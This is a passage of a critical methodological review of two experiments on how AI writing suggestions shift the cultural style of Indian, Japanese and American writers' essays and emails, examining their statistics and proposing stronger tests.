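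The most frequent three-word sequences for the leave email, such as "finds you well", were not obviously tied to any one country. "Western" is also an inexact label for the food suggestions, since they included sushi, which is Japanese. Sushi may have appeared as a default favourite food because it is popular in American cities, or because people often write about it in English.

The researchers then compared what the Indians in the two conditions wrote about. The table gives two versions of the result for public figures, because the main text and the appendix disagree:

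| Subject of the Indian essays | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |
| Christmas | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |
| An Indian public figure, main text | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| An Indian public figure, appendix | 13 of 24 (54%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |

The three sushi essays are weak evidence of influence, though they look like the best available, since sushi was among the first suggestions and nobody chose it unaided. If three of the 60 Indians were going to write about sushi anyway, all three would land by chance in the group of 36 who had suggestions about one time in five. Five people in that group wrote about Christmas, close to the 4.5 expected from the unaided rate. Christmas is also a poor marker of Western influence, because India has millions of Christians and three of the unaided Indians chose it.

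According to the main text, suggestions reduced the share of Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure from 54% to 44%. The appendix in which Agarwal and colleagues list every choice does not support this. The main text seems to have counted people in the group without suggestions but names in the group with them. Without suggestions, 13 people chose an Indian figure, and their list has nine Indian names. The list for the group with suggestions has 16 Indian names, but five people chose the film star Shah Rukh Khan and four chose Kalam, so 23 of the 36 people chose an Indian figure. When people are counted in both groups, the share rose from 54% to 64% with suggestions. A ten-point difference in either direction is not evidence of an effect, because its standard error is about 13 points for groups of this size.

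The appendix also shows that 11 of the 24 Indians without suggestions wrote about figures on the non-Indian list, including Warren Buffett, the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and Kim Namjoon of the South Korean band BTS. An essay about a foreign celebrity is therefore weak evidence that the writer used an assistant. A fall in Indian names would not necessarily have meant a move toward the West, since the non-Indian list includes Namjoon.

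Based on the logs, few people seem to have simply taken the first name suggested. The paper opens with a cartoon of a user who plans to write about Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone instead. Two Indian participants with suggestions wrote about Stallone, and none without suggestions did. But no Indian participant's final choice was the first celebrity suggested, so if either writer got the idea from the assistant, it came from a later suggestion.

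Agarwal and colleagues describe only a possible change in preferences and warn that the small sample limits their conclusions. They note that participants often passed over the first suggestions in favour of what they actually liked. They also point out that each person wrote under only one condition, so nobody can tell what a particular participant would have chosen without the assistant. With the public-figure result corrected, the results no longer even appear to follow a consistent trend. A larger study might still find an effect, since GPT-4o's first suggestions were so one-sided, but this one doesn't establish that suggestions made Indians write about more Western things.

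### Diwali and biryani

To study descriptions, the researchers compared essays that Indians wrote on the same subject with and without suggestions. Their main examples are two essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, and two on biryani, a spiced rice dish.

The writer without suggestions placed Diwali between October and November and described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, setting off crackers and eating sweets over at least four days, and lighting the house with earthen lamps. The family also worships cows. In the essay with suggestions, the attraction of Diwali is its "lights and sweets". The family cleans or paints the house to welcome prosperity, and everyone wears new clothes and exchanges gifts. The essay describes the festival as a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", full of "happiness and warmth".

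The second essay doesn't mention Laxmi, the cows or the four days. It also leaves out worship, a large omission for a religious festival. Its phrases about gatherings, gifts and warmth aren't false, as the researchers acknowledge, but they would fit Christmas or Thanksgiving just as well.

The biryani essays differ in a similar way. The unaided writer makes chicken biryani in the style of Malabar, a coastal region in the south, and mentions nutmeg. The dish is served with raita (a yogurt sauce), lemon pickle and date chutney, and the writer adds that the Mughals are supposed to have brought it to India. The writer with suggestions praises "rich flavors and spices", aromatic basmati rice, tender meat and a "unique taste", says that the dish melts in the mouth, and asks readers which type of biryani is their favourite, as a food blogger might. This essay doesn't mention pickle, chutney or the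 dish's history. Agarwal and colleagues argue that words like "rich" and "aromatic" subtly exoticise Indian food, presenting it as an outsider might.

The paper's example essays show a less clear contrast between writing with and without suggestions than its summary does. The paper reports that Diwali essays written with suggestions left out details such as firecrackers and rangolis, which are decorative patterns on the ground. But in its example, the writer with suggestions bursts fireworks and calls the lamps by their Indian name, diyas. The paper also reports that biryani essays written with suggestions lacked regional variations, but the one it prints mentions the biryani of Hyderabad. The writer who called nutmeg an "exotic" ingredient had no suggestions.

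The additional essay pairs in Agarwal and colleagues' appendix are also mixed. The essays on Onam, a harvest festival in the state of Kerala, fit their account well. The unaided writer explains that the festive meal includes meat or fish in northern Kerala but is mainly vegetarian further south, and names the new clothes worn on the day, onakkodi. The writer with suggestions mentions flowers, traditional attire, cultural events, and family and friends. In the essays on dosa, a thin savoury pancake, the unaided writer lists chutney ingredients, while the writer with suggestions says that dosa is popular "in India and beyond" and can be filled with potatoes or cheese.

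The essays on Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, show that people who write with suggestions can still include religious detail. The writer with suggestions describes getting up early, bathing, praying at home and offering a dish called Ugadi pachadi to the family's deities before everyone eats it. The unaided writer also mentions the dish, and explains that it stands for accepting both difficulty and happiness. In the essays on Pongal, a harvest festival, the unaided writer describes "drawing colours on the grounds", while the one with suggestions uses the proper word, kolams. Suggestions may help some people find a specific term, even if they more often supply general ones.

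These examples show what generic phrasing looks like, but not how common it was. Different people wrote the two essays in each pair, so one writer may have been more devout or more interested in cooking. The researchers also chose the pairs as illustrations, and they did not report how many cultural details appeared across all the essays. Counting them would be simple. Readers who did not know which essays were written with the assistant could mark every named dish, deity, ritual and place, and then compare the totals per 100 words.

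Still, the assistant's design makes the pattern plausible. GPT-4o received the topic and the words typed so far, but no information about the writer's home or family. After "We celebrate with", a phrase like "family and friends" suits nearly everyone, whereas the name of a particular dish would usually be wrong. The essays were also short. At a reliance of 0.53, about 26 words of a 50-word essay come from the assistant, which leaves 24 for the writer's own details. In the Sarvam-M trial, descriptions stayed generic even when the system prompt identified the user as Indian, which supports this account.

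Less effort could also be part of the explanation. Indians with suggestions spent about a minute and a half less on each task, and people who write quickly may leave out details whatever tool they use.

It is also unclear whether the lost detail is a sign of Westernisation, because the content analysis covered only the Indian essays. The team chose those essays because their statistical comparisons had suggested a stronger effect on Indian writing than on American. American essays about Thanksgiving may also have lost the names of relatives and dishes in favour of warmth and togetherness, in which case the suggestions made everyone's descriptions vaguer. Evidence that the American essays kept such details would greatly strengthen the case that the assistant served Indian writers worse.

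## Did the Indian essays move toward American writing? The tests and their weaknesses

The comparison of Diwali and biryani essays covered only Indian writers. Agarwal and colleagues base the claim in their title, that suggestions homogenize writing "toward Western styles", on statistical tests of all 472 essays from both countries. The tests give fairly good evidence that Indian and American essays became more alike when people wrote with suggestions. The evidence that the Indians moved further than the Americans is much weaker, and most of the tests don't cleanly separate style from subject matter.

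### Similarity between essays

The researchers calculated the embedding similarity of every Indian essay to every American essay on the same topic. The 24 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote without suggestions produced 696 pairs per topic, or 2,784 in all, with an average similarity of 0.48. The 36 Indians and 29 Americans who wrote with suggestions produced 4,176 pairs in all, with an average of 0.54. The effect size, d = 0.44, is just under medium by the usual convention.

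Essays by people from the same country also became more alike, with effect sizes of 0.26 among the Indians and 0.33 among the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues compared these two increases and found no significant difference (p = 0.30). An assistant that offers everyone the same phrases makes all essays more similar, so part of the rise in similarity between the countries may be unrelated to culture. Roughly, the gap between two groups narrows only if similarity rises more between them than within them. The published statistics imply that similarity rose by 0.03 to 0.04 within each country and by 0.05 to 0.06 between them. The difference of about 0.02 suggests that the two countries' essays drew together. The researchers note that the effect was larger between countries than within them, but they did not test that difference.

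The t-test behind the main result treats the 6,960 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 118 people, and each essay appears in many pairs. An unaided Indian writer's essay on food, for example, appears in 29 pairs, one for each unaided American. If she describes an obscure dish in an unusual way, all 29 scores fall, so they provide little more information about Indian writers in general than a single score would. If each person could appear in only one pair, there would be at most 53 Indian–American pairs.

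Political scientists face the same problem when they study pairs of countries, because every pair that includes France shares whatever is peculiar to France. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) treats two pairs as independent only if they share no country. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) proposed a way to estimate uncertainty for such data.

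A rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. Suppose a quarter of the variation in the scores comes from the Indian writer, another quarter from the American writer, and the rest from the particular combination. Suppose also that someone who is unusual on one topic isn't especially likely to be unusual on the next. The standard error of the rise is then about 0.095 standard deviations, nearly four times what the t-test assumed. A rise of 0.44 would still be more than four standard errors. If each person's peculiarities carried through all four essays, the rise would be a little over two standard errors. So the essays very probably did become more alike, but the study's smaller differences are much more vulnerable to this problem.

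It is less clear whether the essays became more alike in style or in content, because general-purpose embeddings mix the two, as *Focus On Facts* (2026) also notes. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), which used 319 posts by 30 students, a general-purpose embedding matched posts by the same student fairly well, probably because students tended to post within one course and so wrote about the same things. An embedding trained to ignore content matched them better.

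Agarwal and colleagues compared essays only within a topic, so food essays were not compared with emails, but an essay on pizza could still be compared with one on biryani. *Content vs. Form* (2026) notes that embeddings also capture patterns of wording and syntax, so the scores do not measure content alone. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could reflect shared subjects, stock phrases or sentence structure, in unknown proportions.

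### Which group moved

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show which group's writing moved toward the other's. To look for a direction, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. Similarity was higher in both comparisons than when neither group had suggestions, with an effect size of 0.22 when only the Indians had them and 0.12 when only the Americans did. By convention, the first effect is small and the second is negligible. They conclude that the assistant may be pushing Indian writing toward Western styles more than it pushes American writing toward Indian ones.

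That conclusion depends on the difference between 0.22 and 0.12, which they did not test. On the same rough assumptions as before, the standard error of this difference is also about 0.095, so the gap of 0.10 is about one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in three. For the gap to reach two standard errors, differences between writers on each side would have to account for less than about 6% of the variation in scores, which seems low for essays about people's own tastes.

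The Indians also took more of their text from the assistant, with an average reliance of 0.53 against the Americans' 0.42. If movement were proportional to reliance, the Americans' movement of 0.12 would predict about 0.15 for the Indians. Heavier use would then explain only part of the gap, but the rest is well within the uncertainty.

Agarwal and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that, in purely causal terms, the difference in reliance could look like a confounding factor, an outside difference that produces the result. But they count the difference as a finding, because they see higher trust in AI and heavier use of it as cultural characteristics themselves. They argue that researchers who adjusted for it could miss the harm that the assistant does.

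The reply works for one question, which is what happens to writing in both countries when a company gives them the same assistant. Heavier use in India is part of what produces the effect, so adjusting for it would understate the effect. But Agarwal and colleagues also attribute the stronger convergence of Indian writing to Western bias in the model. To support that, they would have to compare Indians and Americans who took equal amounts of text from the assistant, because Americans who used it as heavily might have moved just as far. Even if a difference remained, it would not show that Indian essays were moving toward American prose rather than toward the model's default, since unaided American essays may have started closer to that default.

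### Guessing the writer's country

The researchers also trained two classifiers to predict from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American, one on essays written without suggestions and the other on essays written with them. Both used logistic regression, which gives each of the embedding's 3,072 numbers a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

| Essays | Correct without suggestions | Correct with suggestions | Always guessing the larger group |
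|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% | about 55% |
| Emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% | about 55% |

The last column gives the baseline for judging accuracy. Americans wrote 55% of the essays written without suggestions, so a program that always answered "American" would be right 55% of the time. Across all four tasks, the classifier's advantage over such a program fell from 36 points to 28. The writer's country became somewhat harder to detect but was still detectable in most essays. The second classifier was less accurate even though it was trained on more essays (260 against 212), which makes the drop a little more convincing.

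Agarwal and colleagues tested the fall in accuracy with cross-validation. For each condition, they divided the essays into 20 parts (called folds), trained the classifier on 19, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test. A t-test on the two sets of 20 accuracy scores gave p = 0.03. The t-test assumes that the scores in each set are independent, but any two of the 20 training sets share 18 of their 19 folds, so the scores come from nearly identical classifiers.

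Statisticians have shown that this can make results look more certain than they are. According to *Cross-validation* (2021), the usual 95% intervals can miss the true error two to three times as often as they should. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked such intervals against held-out data from more than 1,800 datasets and found that they contained the right value only 55% of the time. That figure comes from five-fold intervals on tabular data, not prose, so it doesn't transfer directly. The most popular t-tests based on cross-validation also have no guarantee of correctness, according to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020).

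There is some evidence for the fall in the classifier's accuracy apart from the faulty test. The percentages correspond to about 192 correct guesses out of 212 essays written without suggestions and 217 out of 260 written with them. If the essays were all independent, comparing these two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.02. But each person wrote four essays, and if the classifier's successes on one person's essays had a correlation even slightly above 0.1, the p-value would exceed the conventional threshold of 0.05.

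The paper also does not describe keeping each person's four essays in the same fold, so the classifier may have trained on three of them and been tested on the fourth. It could then succeed by recognising that person's habits or home state instead of anything typical of the country. If suggestions hid those personal habits, accuracy would fall even if the average Indian and American styles stayed just as far apart. Roth measured this kind of leak in one dataset of advertisement clicks, where it inflated the score by only about 0.01 on a scale that runs to 1. Four essays by one author could leak more, since people's prose is fairly distinctive.

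### Style or cultural keywords?

A classifier can identify many Indian writers from words such as "Diwali". If writers who received AI suggestions used fewer such words, the classifier's accuracy would fall even if their style didn't change. Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in two ways.

The researchers first ran the classifier on random subsets of the numbers in each embedding. The subsets ranged from 12 to 3,072 numbers in steps of 10, with ten drawn at each size. At every size, the classifier was less accurate on essays written with AI suggestions. The researchers argue that a very small random subset is unlikely to capture explicit cultural references, so the drop must reflect deeper changes in style.

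This argument fails because an embedding spreads information across many dimensions instead of using particular numbers for particular words. A random handful of dimensions can retain much of that information, so deleting the rest doesn't necessarily remove a word like "Diwali". Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed half the dimensions from six embedding models and lost less than 10% of performance on average across 26 retrieval and classification tasks.

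Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, cut embeddings much further, also using logistic regression, on tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Two large models lost very little accuracy with just 8 of several thousand dimensions, and keeping the first dimensions or random ones made no real difference. A smaller model, E5-large, got steadily worse as they removed dimensions, and neither study seems to have tested the OpenAI embedding that Agarwal and colleagues used, so it is uncertain how much content Agarwal and colleagues' smallest subsets kept. But if even 12 dimensions are enough to identify an essay as being about an Indian festival, the keyword explanation also predicts lower accuracy at every size, and the test can't exclude it.

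The emails are better evidence, because a request for leave needs fewer cultural references than an essay on a favourite festival. Even so, the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% for emails written without suggestions to 60% for those written with them. It got about 39 of the 65 emails written with suggestions right, and always answering "Indian" would have got 36, so it could hardly tell the two countries apart.

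The published effect size of 3.56 for this drop is misleading because it compares averages over what appear to be only five folds per condition, not individual emails. The drop itself is better supported than the one across all tasks, because each person wrote only one email and so nobody's writing could appear in both the training and the test data. Counting each email as one case gives a drop of 23 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so the true drop could be anywhere from under 10 points to almost 40. That standard error doesn't account for the instability of a classifier trained on so few texts.

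Even the emails can contain keywords, because the prompt asked people to explain why they needed to be away, and an unaided writer could mention a festival, a relative's wedding or a city. The result also doesn't show which group's writing moved toward the other's, since both groups may have accepted the same stock office phrases.

### Vocabulary and grammar

Agarwal and colleagues give vocabulary as an example of the change. Without suggestions, the Indian essays repeated words more than the American ones, as shown by their lower type-token ratio (d = 0.41, p = 0.003). With suggestions, the Indian ratio rose, the American ratio did not change, and the remaining difference was tiny (d = 0.04, p = 0.75). The researchers conclude that the assistant eliminated the natural difference between the groups.

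But a significant difference in one condition and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the difference changed significantly. With samples of this size, a d of 0.28 without suggestions would be significant and a d of 0.24 with them would not, although the two are practically the same. The proper test is whether the gap shrank by more than chance would explain. It shrank by 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.19 if every essay is treated as independent. That result is right at the conventional threshold for significance, and allowing for the four essays per writer would probably make it non-significant. Agarwal and colleagues ran this kind of test for writing time and for similarity within each country, but they report none for vocabulary or the direction of movement.

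The vocabulary result is more informative than the similarity scores because it gives a separate average for each group. The pattern is what one would expect if only the Indians moved. But they started with the lower ratio, so any increase would have brought them closer to the Americans. A varied vocabulary is also not distinctively American, and a rise could mean that the suggestions helped people find words in their second language.

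Suggestions might also have made Indian essays look more American merely by removing grammar mistakes. To check, the researchers ran all the essays through LanguageTool, an open-source program with more than 6,000 grammar rules. They turned off its spelling rules because it marked Indian names as errors. Detected errors fell in both groups, but the drop was statistically significant only in the American essays (p = 0.04), not in the Indian ones (p = 0.18). If correction were the main cause of the convergence, errors should have fallen more in the Indian essays, where the researchers expected more of them.

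The two p-values again do not show a difference between the countries. The reported statistics imply effects of similar size, about 0.15 for the Americans and 0.10 for the Indians on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete separation. Similar effects are enough to count against the idea that the assistant only fixed grammar.

The error counts don't rule out a broader effect of fluency, because a rule-based checker misses wording that is unusual but grammatical. The unaided Diwali writer says "I used to worship goddess Laxmi", and the unaided Ugadi writer says "We used to wear new dress". Both seem to be describing what they still do every year, a common use of "used to" in Indian English. A checker is unlikely to flag "I used to worship", but a model trained mainly on other varieties would be unlikely to suggest it. Error counts can't settle whether replacing it corrects a learner's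 English or erases an Indian style, because that depends on which standard the reader applies.

### What a stronger test would need

Some of the problems could be fixed by reanalyzing the existing essays. A permutation test would account for both the repeated writers and the overlapping pairs. Within each country, it would randomly reassign people to the groups with and without suggestions, keeping each person's four essays together, and recalculate the gap between the two directional effects. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value would be the share of random gaps at least as large as the real one.

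The same approach works for the classifier if each person's essays stay in one fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) specifies that researchers must shuffle labels at the level of the independent unit, here the writer, and retrain the whole system after every shuffle. Researchers could also train the classifier only on unaided essays and then test it on the essays written with suggestions. If it misclassified Indian writers as American much more often than the reverse, that would be better evidence of the direction of change than an overall loss of accuracy.

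To separate style from content, researchers could replace the names of foods, festivals, people and places with neutral placeholders and repeat the tests. They could also use a style embedding such as CISR. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, reports that CISR learns from pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, which makes it less likely to rely on subject matter. Researchers would still need to check how well it works on texts as short as these.

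Other problems require a new experiment. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having each person write both with and without suggestions, so that each writer serves as their own baseline. The experiment should also be much larger. If the true gap between the directional effects is 0.10 and the earlier assumptions hold, a study with the original design would need roughly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Another group could use an assistant with a different default, to separate this model's effect from the effect of having any assistant. Varying how often suggestions appear would help researchers compare the two countries at similar levels of reliance.

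No one appears to have replicated or reanalyzed the style tests. The Sarvam-M trial compared its essays only with unaided Indian ones, so it did not test whether they moved toward American writing. According to Sakai and colleagues, a study by Gao and colleagues also found that Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans, which supports the difference in use but not the claims about style. Later papers still cite those claims as established. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) repeats the rise from 0.48 to 0.54, describes the movement in the other direction as negligible, and accepts that the original checks ruled out grammar correction and missing cultural nouns as explanations.

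## The Japan–United States email experiment: drafts in two communication styles

Agarwal and colleagues gave every writer the same model with the same defaults, so they could not test whether changing the style of the suggestions would change the writing. Sakai and colleagues tested this in September 2026, using whole email drafts. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The main analysis covers 86 employees in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each wrote three emails to a superior: one alone, one with a low-context (direct) draft and one with a high-context (indirect and deferential) draft. In both countries the emails followed the style of the draft, and the largest shift occurred when Americans received the high-context draft.

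### Three emails and six drafts

Participants wrote in their native language about three awkward situations. In one, the writer needs three days off this week for a close friend's wedding, and the boss is known to refuse late requests. In another, the boss wants to change the data collection method halfway through a project, and the writer thinks this will ruin the analysis. In the third, the writer has to turn down a new client proposal because of two existing deadlines.

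Participants always wrote the first email without AI. For the other two, they could press a "Generate Draft" button, which showed a draft the researchers had prepared beforehand. The order of the two styles and the order of the situations varied between participants. Nobody wrote about the same situation twice, so a person's change score might compare an unaided leave request with an assisted refusal. Rotating the situations makes such differences roughly cancel out in the group averages, but individual scores remain noisy.

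To obtain the drafts, Sakai and colleagues started with nine candidate situations, three of each type. They asked three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write an email for each situation, once from an English prompt and once from a Japanese one. This produced 54 drafts, six for each situation. For each type, they kept the situation with the widest gap in style among its six drafts and used the two drafts at the extremes. All three low-context drafts came from English prompts and all three high-context drafts from Japanese prompts.

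Gemini wrote both drafts of the leave request. These are excerpts from the English versions:

| Part of the email | Low-context draft | High-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I hope this email finds you well." | "I apologize for contacting you while you are away." |
| The boss's policy | "which I fully respect" | "I am truly sorry" |
| The request | "truly not an option for me" (missing the wedding) | "I humbly ask for your permission" |
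| Closing | "Thank you for considering my urgent request." | "I apologize for this selfish request" |

The high-context draft contains five apologies and the low-context one contains none. The drafts also differ in content. The low-context draft asks for Wednesday to Friday off, while the high-context one asks for Thursday evening to Sunday. In the disagreement over data collection, the low-context draft proposes two alternatives and offers to prepare an impact assessment, while the high-context one only asks the boss to reconsider. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the whole draft, not only its politeness.

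The Americans also received the high-context drafts in translation. Two of the three open with "Thank you for your hard work", a routine greeting in Japanese offices that sounds odd in an American's email to a boss. An American who kept that line had adopted a translated Japanese formula rather than become more polite in the American manner.

### What the marker score counts

The researchers counted 20 kinds of marker in each email. Eight are forms of indirectness, such as hedges, understatement, rhetorical questions and disagreement that the reader has to infer. The other 12 soften an imposition and include apologies, thanks, polite request forms, offers of an easy way to decline, and stock greetings. One sentence can contain several markers. For example, "I apologize, but would it be possible to reconsider the timing?" has both an apology and a polite request form.

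Researchers often take the national difference for granted, so it was worth measuring directly. In *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?*, Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) reviewed studies that sort countries into high-context and low-context cultures and found that most relied on inadequate evidence, with mixed and often contradictory findings. In the unaided emails, Japanese participants scored significantly higher than Americans (p < 0.001). The difference came mainly from apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely", all of which are listed as softeners rather than indirectness markers. The emails therefore support the idea that Japanese employees write more deferentially to a boss, but they provide less evidence about Hall's original idea that high-context speakers leave meaning unstated.

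Some of the markers may not be typically Japanese. Lee, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States*, had 152 people write an email asking for a favour. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to include an apology, but less likely to include thanks. Sakai and colleagues count both as high-context, so an American's email scores as more Japanese if it includes thanks.

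"I hope this email finds you well" also counts as a high-context marker, even though it opens the low-context leave request. In the autocomplete experiment, GPT-4o suggested a similar phrase to both Indians and Americans, and it had no obvious link to any country. A higher score can therefore reflect routine email filler. This matters more when interpreting a small change in either group than when comparing the two drafts, whose apologies clearly differ.

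### How far the emails moved

Across both countries, low-context drafts lowered the score by an average of 2.09 markers per 100 words from the unaided email, and high-context drafts raised it by 2.60. Both changes were statistically significant. The averages for each country differ a good deal:

| Writers and draft | Change from unaided email (markers per 100 words) | Share of final email taken from the draft |
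|---|---|---|
| Japanese, low-context | −3.70 | 0.869 |
| Japanese, high-context | +0.23 | 0.904 |
| Americans, low-context | −0.53 | 0.945 |
| Americans, high-context | +4.90 | 0.937 |

A change of 4.90 is large, equivalent to about five more apologies, hedges or courtesies in a 100-word email than the writer would normally use.

This is stronger causal evidence than the India–United States experiment provided. The same people received drafts in both styles, and their emails moved in opposite directions. Being offered help, typing less or getting tired can't explain that difference, because they applied equally to both drafts. The score also shows which group moved and in which direction, unlike the similarity scores for the Indian and American essays.

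Americans writing in English shifted toward a Japanese style, and by more than the Japanese shifted toward an American one. If drift only affected people outside the West, it might reflect weaker English or greater trust in AI. Here, the style of the draft determined the direction of the shift. An assistant could therefore be expected to pull users' emails toward its own default style, whether that default is American or Japanese.

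The two groups also converged under both drafts. The low-context draft reduced the Japanese lead in markers by 3.17, and the high-context draft by 4.67. The study's regression coefficients imply, very roughly, an initial lead of about 3. If so, the groups ended about level with the low-context draft, and the Americans ended around 1.5 markers ahead with the high-context draft.

*Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, reports a similar effect on politeness in a smaller experiment. Its 52 participants wrote emails with AI suggestions that used different kinds of politeness. They tended to mirror the kind they saw, and non-native English speakers did so more, partly because they relied more on the tool. Participants who saw more deferential suggestions also tended to see their relationship with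 the recipient as more distant. Sakai and colleagues did not ask about this, but this result suggests that a very apologetic draft could affect how an employee sees the boss as well as how the email reads.

### Do mismatched drafts have more influence?

Sakai and colleagues also conclude that drafts "exert more influence" when they clash with the user's culture, and report that mismatched drafts shifted style 10 to 16 times as much as matched ones. The published averages give ratios of about 9 for the Americans and 16 for the Japanese. Small changes in the shifts from matched drafts would alter these ratios substantially because those shifts are close to zero. If the Japanese had shifted by 0.46 instead of 0.23 with the high-context draft, which matched their culture, their ratio would have been 8.

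A simpler explanation is that people kept most of whatever draft they received. Suppose one writer normally uses 9 markers per 100 words and another uses 5, and both receive a draft with 4. If each takes 90% of the email from the draft and writes the rest in their usual style, then:

shift = 0.9 × (draft score − usual score)

The first writer moves by −4.5 and the second by −0.9. Both move the same share of their distance to the draft, but the first moves five times as far because she starts further away.

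If mismatched drafts had extra influence, people would move a larger *share* of the distance to a mismatched draft than to a matched one. The reliance figures show no sign of this. Japanese writers took less of their email from the mismatched draft than from the matched one, a small but significant difference, and Americans took practically the same amount from both. If culture affected how people treated the drafts, it seems to have made the Japanese writers slightly resistant to the unfamiliar one. Sakai and colleagues suggest this is because too little deference toward a superior can give offence in a Japanese office, while too much does an American very little harm.

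The statistical tests don't settle the matter either. The researchers fitted a separate model for each country and reported that the two drafts' effects differed by 4.03 markers for the Japanese and 5.44 for the Americans. These figures correspond to the gaps between the signed changes in the table, such as −3.70 and +0.23. A group that moved by −2 with one draft and +2 with the other would pass this test easily, even though both drafts had moved it equally far. The test combining both countries has a similar problem. Its result, 1.50, is how much more swapping drafts changed American emails than Japanese ones (5.43 against 3.93). If each group had moved 4 markers with its mismatched draft and none with its matched draft, as the hypothesis predicts, the same calculation would give zero.

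The averages are far enough apart that mismatched drafts very likely did produce larger shifts. This matters in practice even without any special mechanism, because people whose habits are furthest from a model's default can lose the most of their own style. But it doesn't mean that people are more open to a draft because it is unfamiliar.

The analysis also suggests that little of a writer's own style may survive. The coefficient for the unaided score was −0.93, so for each additional marker in a person's unaided email, the change with a draft was 0.93 lower. Two colleagues in the same country who used 4 and 9 markers unaided would be expected to differ by only about 0.35 markers with the same draft. Sakai and colleagues read this coefficient as showing that people with higher unaided scores shifted less. Since it applies to signed changes, it is better evidence that everyone ended up with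 similar scores.

Part of that levelling is probably noise. One email is a poor measure of someone's usual style, particularly when it concerns a different situation, and people who score unusually high on one email tend to score closer to average on the next. Judging the size of this effect would require a second unaided email from each person.

Most of the shift also seems to be copying. In the study's example of an American email written with a high-context draft, the request "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change" is the draft's wording. The researchers say that viewing and editing a draft changed people's "own writing", but the scores only show that it changed the emails they submitted. Scoring only the words participants added could show whether they also imitated the style, for example whether Americans with the high-context draft wrote extra apologies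 of their own.

Writers who rely heavily on an AI draft can still change its style by adding a few words to restore an apology or deleting a sentence that alters the email's force. In the security centre studied in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts removed the AI's recommended action from 34 of 108 reports, yet those reports still had a median reuse score of 94.2% because the analysts had kept the account of the incident. The Japanese participants may have made similar edits on a smaller scale. Swapping one draft for the other changed their emails by 3.93 markers, compared with 5.43 for the Americans, and their lower reliance would explain a drop only to about 5.1. They may have added courtesies to the direct draft or removed some from the deferential one. The drafts may also have differed less in Japanese than in English.

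### The missing Americans

The main analysis includes only people who requested a draft both times. In Japan, 86 of 89 participants did so (96.6%), but in the United States only 89 of 139 did (64.0%). Americans who requested no drafts mostly said they wanted to express themselves authentically or did not trust AI to write well. One preferred to write "from how I really felt". Of the Japanese participants, 54% said they used AI writing tools often or very often, compared with 35% of the Americans who remained in the analysis.

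Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that researchers often distort their estimates by excluding people, or adjusting the analysis, based on something the treatment could have affected. That could have happened here, because a participant who disliked the first draft might have declined the second and been excluded. But only 9 of the 228 participants requested the first draft and then declined the second. Most of those excluded had declined the first draft before seeing any, so its style can't have put them off.

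The statistical model also adjusts for AI reliance, which the style of the draft clearly affected among the Japanese participants. Montgomery and colleagues advise against this kind of adjustment, but it made little difference here. The gap between the effects of the two drafts is 4.75 markers with the adjustments and 4.69 in the plain averages.

The exclusions matter much more for what the American figure represents. The shift of 4.90 describes Americans who use drafts, but an employer who installs an assistant also has staff who ignore it. If people write as usual when they don't request a draft, and those who requested only one draft moved as much as those who requested both, then offering the mismatched draft would shift the average email by about 3.6 markers in each country. The Americans' apparently larger shift would disappear because fewer of them requested drafts.

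### Imagined bosses, translation and a single coder

Participants only imagined sending these emails. Before they submitted an email, a message asked whether they would be willing to send it to a real superior. People with nothing at stake may accept a draft to finish sooner, an objection that Jo and Raghavan (2026) raise against experiments of this kind in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches, half of them with a chatbot. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with the chatbot, the people rewarded for originality copied less of its text and wrote more varied pitches. The stories showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with that incentive, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people writing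 alone.

So the shares above 0.85 could well be lower where the wording matters to the writer. But a request for leave doesn't need to be original, and an employee who fears annoying the boss might either rewrite the draft carefully or keep it because it looks safe. The analysts in the security centre kept most drafts nearly whole even though they were filing real reports under their own names, so heavy reuse also happens outside online experiments.

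A smaller problem is that the unaided email always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected both assisted emails. For example, if people became half a marker less polite with each new task, the results would overstate how much the low-context draft lowered scores and understate how much the high-context draft raised them. Comparing the two drafts with each other largely avoids this problem because their order varied.

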